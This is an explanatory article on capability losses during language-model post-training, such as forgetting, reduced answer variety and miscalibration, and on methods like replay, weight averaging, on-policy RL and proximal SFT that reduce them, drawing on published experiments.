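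Apertus provides the best evidence that RL has a general benefit. Xu and colleagues set aside six tests that they never used to choose checkpoints. During RL, the average score on these tests rose by 2.0 points for the 8B model and 2.5 for the 70B model, close to the gains on the 37 development tests.

The individual results are less consistent. At 70B, the AGIEval score rose by 11.0 points, but the score on mLogiQA, a multilingual logic test, fell by 2.5. One of the six tests is GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version of GSM8K, so it hardly counts as a new task. AGIEval and ARC-Challenge are multiple-choice tests, and the RL data includes multiple-choice legal questions, so some of the gains on them may come from practice with the format.

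The losses are also hard to interpret. Apertus 70B lost 3.1 points on MMLU during RL with thinking turned off but gained 3.2 with it turned on, so RL can't simply have erased the knowledge. A shorter answering style is one possible cause, since the model's average response on chat tests shrank from 367 to 253 tokens. But MMLU-Pro fell in both modes, by 1.9 points without thinking and 4.8 with it, so the model may also have lost some ability.

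The most dramatic loss, on HumanEval, is probably due to a problem with the output. With thinking on, the score fell by 13.4 points at 8B and 27.5 at 70B, even though the RL stage rewarded correct code. A loss of programming ability should also have lowered the MBPP score and the HumanEval score with thinking off, but MBPP rose by about 2 points with thinking on, and HumanEval rose slightly with thinking off. Xu and colleagues warn that tests can cut off a reasoning model's answer or fail to find it.

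Even a real gain may come from giving correct answers more often rather than from learning to solve new problems. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites a 2025 finding that RLVR improves a model's first answer without extending its reasoning beyond the base model's. The formula for the best policy fits this view, because it only reweights responses the starting model could already produce. But this doesn't settle the question, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, and making a one-in-a-million solution reliable would in practice be a new ability.

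The same survey describes experiments on synthetic reasoning tasks in which RL generalised to unfamiliar problems when SFT had taught the basic skills separately, but generalised poorly when SFT had used complete reasoning traces. OLMo 3 Think learned from complete traces and still improved on logic puzzles during RL, so the result may not carry over directly to large models with much more varied training data.

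## Losses that the usual benchmark suites miss, and methods that reduce them

The losses described so far come from tests that developers or outside researchers chose to run. The standard suites no longer cover some abilities. For example, TyDiQA scores fell in several older recipes, and evaluations of newer recipes no longer include that test. Other changes, such as less varied answers, don't affect accuracy scores.

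### InstructGPT and the return to pretraining text

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reported that people preferred the answers of OpenAI's InstructGPT to GPT-3's. But RLHF had lowered scores on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, and on HellaSwag and French-to-English translation.

They reduced these losses by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the RLHF stage. The objective became

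$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pre}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

where D_pre is the pretraining data and γ sets how much it counts. The last term rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text well. This is a form of replay, which means training on earlier data again while the model learns something new.

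Replay raised the scores without making people like the answers less. The HellaSwag score ended above GPT-3's, while the reading and translation scores improved but stayed below GPT-3's. A stronger KL penalty worked less well because it lowered the reward and never fully restored the reading scores.

Most later open recipes can't copy this remedy exactly, because the companies behind Llama and Mistral don't publish their pretraining data.

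### Averaging the weights before and after RLHF

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared replay with methods that don't need pretraining data. They mainly used OpenLLaMA 3B, partly because its pretraining data is public, and first fine-tuned it on ShareGPT conversations.

The team mostly used rejection sampling for RLHF. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best response to each prompt, and the team fine-tuned the model on the chosen responses. They then tested common sense, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They measured losses relative to the SFT model, so the results exclude any damage from SFT itself.

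As the reward rose, reading and translation scores kept falling, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. Stopping training early therefore preserves some ability but gives up some reward. Every other remedy tested had the same trade-off, including penalties on changes to the weights, training only a small set of added weights, and keeping the model's outputs close to the old ones.

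The best trade-off came from the simplest method, which averages each weight of the model before RLHF, θ₀, with the same weight afterwards, θ₁:

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

If RLHF changed a weight from 0.50 to 0.60, then averaging with α = 0.2 gives 0.52. Each value of α produces a new model without further training, so trying many values takes little compute. At a given reward, the averaged models kept more of the abilities the model had before RLHF than nearly all the alternatives did, including PPO with three strengths of KL penalty.

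Averaging also beat replay on common sense and translation, though replay did better on reading. Replay used up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data, but even that was only 1.6 billion of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens, or about 0.13%, so the sample may have contained too little text relevant to some abilities.

Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which they say reduces the alignment tax without lowering the reward. By their formula, this keeps only a fifth of what RLHF changed. That probably lowers the reward at least a little, so 0.2 is better used as a starting point for a search over α.

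They explain the success of averaging with a simplified model of two classifiers. Each classifier relies on n features of the input, n_o of which they share, and each feature fails with probability p. Averaging helps more when the two tasks are similar than when they are unrelated, and the difference is

$$F_p\!\left(z\,\sqrt{\frac{2n}{n+n_o}}\right) - F_p(z), \qquad z = (1-p)\,\sqrt{n}$$

where F_p is an increasing function. If the classifiers share no features, the first argument is √2 times the second, and the averaged classifier benefits from having more independent clues. If they share every feature, the difference is zero.

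For language models, this suggests averaging the layers closest to the input, because chat and translation both need a good representation of words. Lin and colleagues tested this by averaging only the first 8 of the 26 layers, which improved the reward and the test scores. They then gave each third of the network its own value of α.

On Zephyr, this layered version raised the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, but a difference below about 2 points could be noise by Sida Wang's rule. The comparison doesn't include Zephyr's SFT model, so it is unclear how much of any loss from DPO the averaging recovered.

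### Forgotten questions behind a steady average

All of these comparisons use average scores, which can hide forgetting even within a single test. Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions before and after a training stage:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong before | 12 | 28 |

The score rises from 60 to 62 because the model now answers 12 questions it used to fail, but it also fails 10 it used to answer correctly, a sixth of its original total. If those 10 were about medicine and the 12 were about algebra, someone who wanted medical answers would be worse off.

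Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count these two kinds of change separately for nearly 30 pairs of models on 12 benchmarks. They also correct for lucky guesses. Assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options. For every correct guess there are then k − 1 wrong ones, so if its accuracy is a, the share of questions it gets right by luck is (1 − a)/(k − 1). If guesses before and after training are independent, luck alone turns this share of answers from right to wrong:

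$$C = \frac{(1-a_{\text{before}})(1-a_{\text{after}})}{k-1}$$

The same share changes from wrong to right by luck. In the example, with four options, C is 0.40 × 0.38 / 3, or about 5%. The corrected loss is therefore 4.9% of the questions and the corrected gain is 6.9%. The difference is still 2 points, because the correction is the same on both sides. (The paper's own example has accuracy falling from 80% to 70% and a raw loss of 10%. It gives a corrected loss of about 6%, but the formula gives 8%.)

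The table shows corrected losses and gains for two company-made assistants, each compared with its base model, as percentages of all questions in the group.

| Question group | Llama 3.1 8B: lost | Llama 3.1 8B: gained | Qwen 2.5 7B: lost | Qwen 2.5 7B: gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.3 | 19.3 | 4.2 | 19.0 |
| Science and technology | 5.9 | 15.1 | 5.4 | 11.9 |
| Logic | 10.9 | 17.0 | 8.4 | 14.6 |
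| Common sense | 6.9 | 11.2 | 5.4 | 17.5 |
| Liberal arts | 7.6 | 9.8 | 6.6 | 5.7 |
| Language | 10.4 | 8.9 | 9.2 | 8.3 |
| Knowledge | 20.6 | 10.8 | 15.0 | 7.5 |
| Culture | 25.3 | 3.9 | 16.5 | 5.2 |
| Total | 10.8 | 11.4 | 8.2 | 11.0 |

Llama gained only 0.6 points overall, but more than a fifth of its answers switched between right and wrong beyond what guessing would explain. Gains were largest in mathematics, while losses exceeded gains in the knowledge and culture groups for both models.

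The "culture" and "knowledge" groups test less than their names suggest. The culture group consists of two BBH tasks, one about sports and one about film recommendations. The knowledge group includes an object-counting task and questions about short stories. The losses in both groups are large, but they aren't clear evidence that the models forgot facts.

Two features of the test could also inflate the counts. The base models saw solved examples, while the assistants had to follow written instructions about the answer format. The models also sampled their answers with some randomness, so even an unchanged model could get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. If it has probability p of answering correctly each time, this happens with probability p(1 − p), which is 25% when p is one half.

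INTELLECT-2, a 32B model which further reinforcement learning had changed very little, lost 1.3% and gained 1.4%. Randomness therefore probably explains only a small part of the larger counts, although weaker models are less consistent and would show more randomness.

Narrow training data caused the largest losses. A 7B version of Nvidia's Nemotron trained to reason about code lost 17.7% and gained 6.7%, and the mathematics model OpenMath2 8B lost 28.8% and gained 4.2%. Some of the lost answers may still be there in a different form. Harmon and colleagues found that the code models often put their answer inside a Python program or gave a number when the test required a letter.

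Larger models generally lost less. Among Qwen 2.5 assistants, the loss fell from 8.5% at 3B to 6.7% at 32B. Harmon and colleagues conclude that the usual post-training pipelines cause much less forgetting than earlier research on sequential training had suggested. The Tülu 3 checkpoints are public, so anyone could count the questions lost at each stage of an open recipe instead of inferring the losses from company-made models.

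### Less varied answers

A model can also answer every question correctly and still lose something, if it starts giving nearly the same answer every time. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured this in 13 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. Each model wrote 16 responses to every prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, stories, code and mathematics. A separate network turned each response into a vector e that represents its meaning, and the variety score is the average distance between pairs:

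$$D = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\big), \qquad K=16$$

Sixteen responses with the same meaning would score 0. The base model scored 0.32 on average, and the finished Think and Instruct models scored 0.12 and 0.11. The table shows how much each stage contributed to the change, as a percentage of the base model's score.

| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
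| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL from the base model | | | −7 | 93% |

SFT removed most of the variety from Think's outputs, and Think's SFT data came from just two reasoning models. Instruct lost less in SFT and more in DPO. Karouzos and colleagues link these different effects of the same training methods to the data.

Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT model, which had only 38% of the variety left. The Instruct data brought that back up to 62%, which suggests that broader data can restore lost variety. But because Instruct was trained from Think, the two versions aren't independent tests of two datasets.

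RL directly from the base model appears to preserve variety much better, but it also improved the answers less. On GSM8K, the base model solved 56% of the problems on the first attempt, the RL-only models 49% to 61%, and Think 93%. Some of the variety that the RL-only models kept was therefore in their wrong answers.

Comparing only the correct responses separated useful variety from mistakes. On IFEval, 83% of the decline in variety remained, so the models had fewer ways of giving a good answer. On MBPP, only 38% remained, so most of the decline came from the models making fewer errors.

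Post-training made success on GSM8K much more reliable but hardly increased the number of problems the model could solve at all. Given 16 attempts, every model, including the base model, solved between 94% and 97% of the problems at least once.

Less varied answers may be an acceptable trade-off. A judge model preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, even though they were 63% less varied. The loss of variety matters more for brainstorming, for questions on which people disagree, and for methods that sample many solutions and choose the best. Turning off Think's written reasoning didn't restore the variety, so the reasoning format alone doesn't explain the loss.

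### Calibration and long documents

A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 80%. A common measure sorts answers into M groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}_m - \mathrm{confidence}_m\big|$$

where n_m of the N answers fall in group m. If a model is 90% confident in every answer and gets 75% right, the error is 0.15. Its benchmark score would be the same if it were 75% confident, so ordinary suites can't detect the problem.

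The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) shows that calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.007 to 0.074 on part of MMLU after post-training with PPO. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) found in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that preference-tuned models become overconfident. They link this to preference collapse, in which a model puts nearly all its probability on one option. Further fine-tuning on questions from the relevant subject reduced the overconfidence.

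One plausible reason is the form of the DPO loss. For one pair, the loss is −log σ(m), where m is the difference that training is meant to increase. If 60% of people prefer the first response and the data contains all their votes, the loss is lowest when σ(m) is 0.6. But most preference datasets contain each pair only once, with a single winner, so the loss keeps falling as m grows, even after σ(m) passes 0.6. The KL penalty in the original RLHF objective doesn't prevent this, because its effect in DPO depends on m staying finite.

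Long documents are another weak point, because most post-training examples are short. In its 2025 report on SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, Hugging Face reported a drop on RULER, which tests whether a model can find and use information in long texts. The team saw the drop after preference tuning but traced it mainly to an earlier stage of reasoning training. The preference data probably contributed, since its examples were at most 24,000 tokens long and the model was meant to handle 128,000.

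The team reversed the loss by merging models. They first averaged several preference-tuned checkpoints, then combined the result (weight 0.9) with an earlier checkpoint that handled long texts well (weight 0.1). The merged model recovered the base model's RULER score on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens.

### When averaging fails

Averaging worked for SmolLM3 and for the RLHF models of Lin and colleagues, but Harmon and colleagues couldn't get it to work reliably. They merged three models with the checkpoints those models had started from:

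| Model | Earlier checkpoint | Result of merging |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B base | Worse than either model on many questions |
| OpenThinker 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Small overall gain, with moderate forgetting |
| OpenThinker3 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Repeated words and often no final answer |

None of the three models had gone through the RLHF stage that Lin and colleagues studied, so this isn't an exact replication, but it does show that their result doesn't extend to every kind of post-training.

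Harmon and colleagues suspect that their checkpoints had drifted too far apart to merge well. To see why distance matters, suppose a network's output is the product of two weights, u × v. The weights (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both give 4, but their average, (0, 0), gives 0. The average of two nearby solutions, such as (2, 2) and (1.9, 2.1), still gives almost 4. Preference tuning usually makes small changes to a model, while training on code or long reasoning can make large ones. Harmon and colleagues also note that they merged only two checkpoints at a time, while other successful work often merged eight or more.

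### Why on-policy training forgets less

Another approach is to choose training that changes the model less, rather than repair it afterwards by averaging. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, separately with SFT and with reinforcement learning. They tried dozens of settings so that they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well.

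Scores on six older tests, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval, hardly changed as the model learned the new task through reinforcement learning, but they fell with SFT, most sharply in the mathematics runs. The reinforcement learning used no KL penalty, so an explicit limit on drift can't explain the difference.

The amount of forgetting followed a simple pattern. It depended on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from its old ones, measured by

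$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\big]$$

where τ is the new task, π₀ the starting model and π the trained one. In the language-model runs, this quantity accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image experiment that the team could run to completion, it accounted for 96%.

Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B. The starting model gives A 40% of the time, B 10% and a wrong answer 50%. Reinforcement learning raises both correct answers in proportion, so the model ends up giving A 80% of the time and B 20%. An SFT dataset might contain only B, and a model trained to match it would always answer B. Both trained models are always right, but the SFT model has moved much further from the starting model. Its KL divergence, in the direction that the RLHF penalty uses, is log 10, or 2.30, compared with log 2, or 0.69, for the reinforcement learning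 model.

If this account is right, SFT should do just as well when its examples are close enough to what the model already writes. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this in the image experiment, where a network that could recognise digits and clothing learned to tell odd digits from even ones. When they chose training labels that kept the KL divergence as low as possible, the network forgot less about clothing with SFT than with reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning also matched that model's trade-off. The training data therefore seems to matter more than the choice between the two methods.

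*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion across several tasks and model families. It attributes the lower forgetting to on-policy data, and finds that the KL penalty and the way of calculating advantages matter less. Sampling new responses at the start of each pass over the data can also reduce forgetting, and takes much less compute than sampling them at every step.

Researchers disagree somewhat about the cause. Shenfeld and colleagues cite a report from the same year in which Lai and colleagues credit learning from wrong answers, which SFT doesn't use. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with an on-policy method that learns only from correct answers. The resulting model also stayed close to the starting model, which favours the on-policy explanation.

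The advantage is harder to see in released models. Harmon and colleagues found that reasoning training by SFT and by reinforcement learning had similar effects. Two models share the same 32B Qwen base. QwQ, which relied heavily on reinforcement learning, lost 5.4% of the questions and gained 10.3%. DeepSeek's distilled model, which used SFT, lost 6.0% and gained 10.0%.

These results suggest that choosing reinforcement learning over SFT makes less difference in a large, varied recipe than in a narrow experiment on a 3B model. They don't refute the controlled experiments, because the two companies used different data and QwQ's training may also have included SFT. Reinforcement learning doesn't always prevent losses. Qwen 2.5 Math 7B Instruct, whose training included GRPO, lost 21.4%, partly because it sometimes produced random text in several languages that had nothing to do with the prompt.

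### Limiting each step of SFT

Many recipes need SFT on solutions that the model couldn't yet write itself, so they can't rely on on-policy data alone. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, borrow PPO's limit on each update for this case. Let ρ_j be the probability of example token t_j under the current model divided by its probability under a recent copy of the model. Their loss is

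$$L_{\text{PSFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_j,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_j,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\big)\big]$$

With ε at 0.28, a token stops affecting the update once its probability is 28% higher than in the recent copy of the model. When that copy is replaced, the probability can rise again. The method therefore limits how fast the model changes, but not how far it can eventually move from its starting point.

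Two assistants were trained on long mathematical solutions. The "other tests" column shows the average score on six tests of science, general knowledge and truthfulness, excluding IFEval.

| Training | Qwen 2.5 7B: maths | Other tests | IFEval | Llama 3.1 8B: maths | Other tests | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 57.5 | 73.9 | 20.1 | 48.5 | 78.1 |
| SFT | 48.0 | 58.5 | 54.4 | 36.8 | 53.3 | 33.5 |
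| SFT with a KL penalty | 47.1 | 57.7 | 55.4 | 34.5 | 51.8 | 34.2 |
| Proximal SFT | 47.0 | 59.3 | 73.0 | 35.9 | 57.5 | 69.8 |
| Proximal SFT after ordinary SFT | 48.2 | 59.1 | 55.1 | 38.4 | 56.9 | 33.1 |

Proximal SFT scored about a point lower than ordinary SFT in mathematics but avoided most of ordinary SFT's collapse on IFEval. Ordinary SFT improved the other six tests on average, so its losses were concentrated in instruction following. Starting with a short period of ordinary SFT gave the best mathematics scores but eliminated proximal SFT's advantage on IFEval.

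Later reinforcement learning on mathematics didn't reverse the losses. IFEval scores stayed at 53.9 and 31.9 for the models that had started with ordinary SFT, and at 73.7 and 71.0 for those that had started with proximal SFT.

Some of the IFEval loss may come from the token limit. Zhu and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens for each IFEval response and 10,240 for the other tests. A model that has learned to write long solutions could hit the lower limit before it reaches the answer, and the proximal version may be cut off less often simply because it writes shorter responses. Counting the unfinished responses from each model would show whether this happened.

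The KL penalty barely improved IFEval here, though the team tried only one strength. It also helped little in InstructGPT and in Lin and colleagues' work. KL divergence predicts forgetting well, but penalizing it can slow the drift without leading the model to a closer solution, because the model still learns from the same distant examples.

Replay is supported by results from the most separate settings, including runs in which Dong and colleagues preserved mathematics performance by keeping 1/256 of the earlier data. It requires suitable data, and earlier SFT examples are easier to obtain than pretraining text. Averaging is the easiest to try, since it needs only two checkpoints and a few evaluations, but it can fail badly when the checkpoints are far apart. On-policy training has the best-controlled evidence, mostly from small models and narrow tasks. Proximal SFT has the least evidence,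 from two models in one paper, and its main benefit was shown on a single test.
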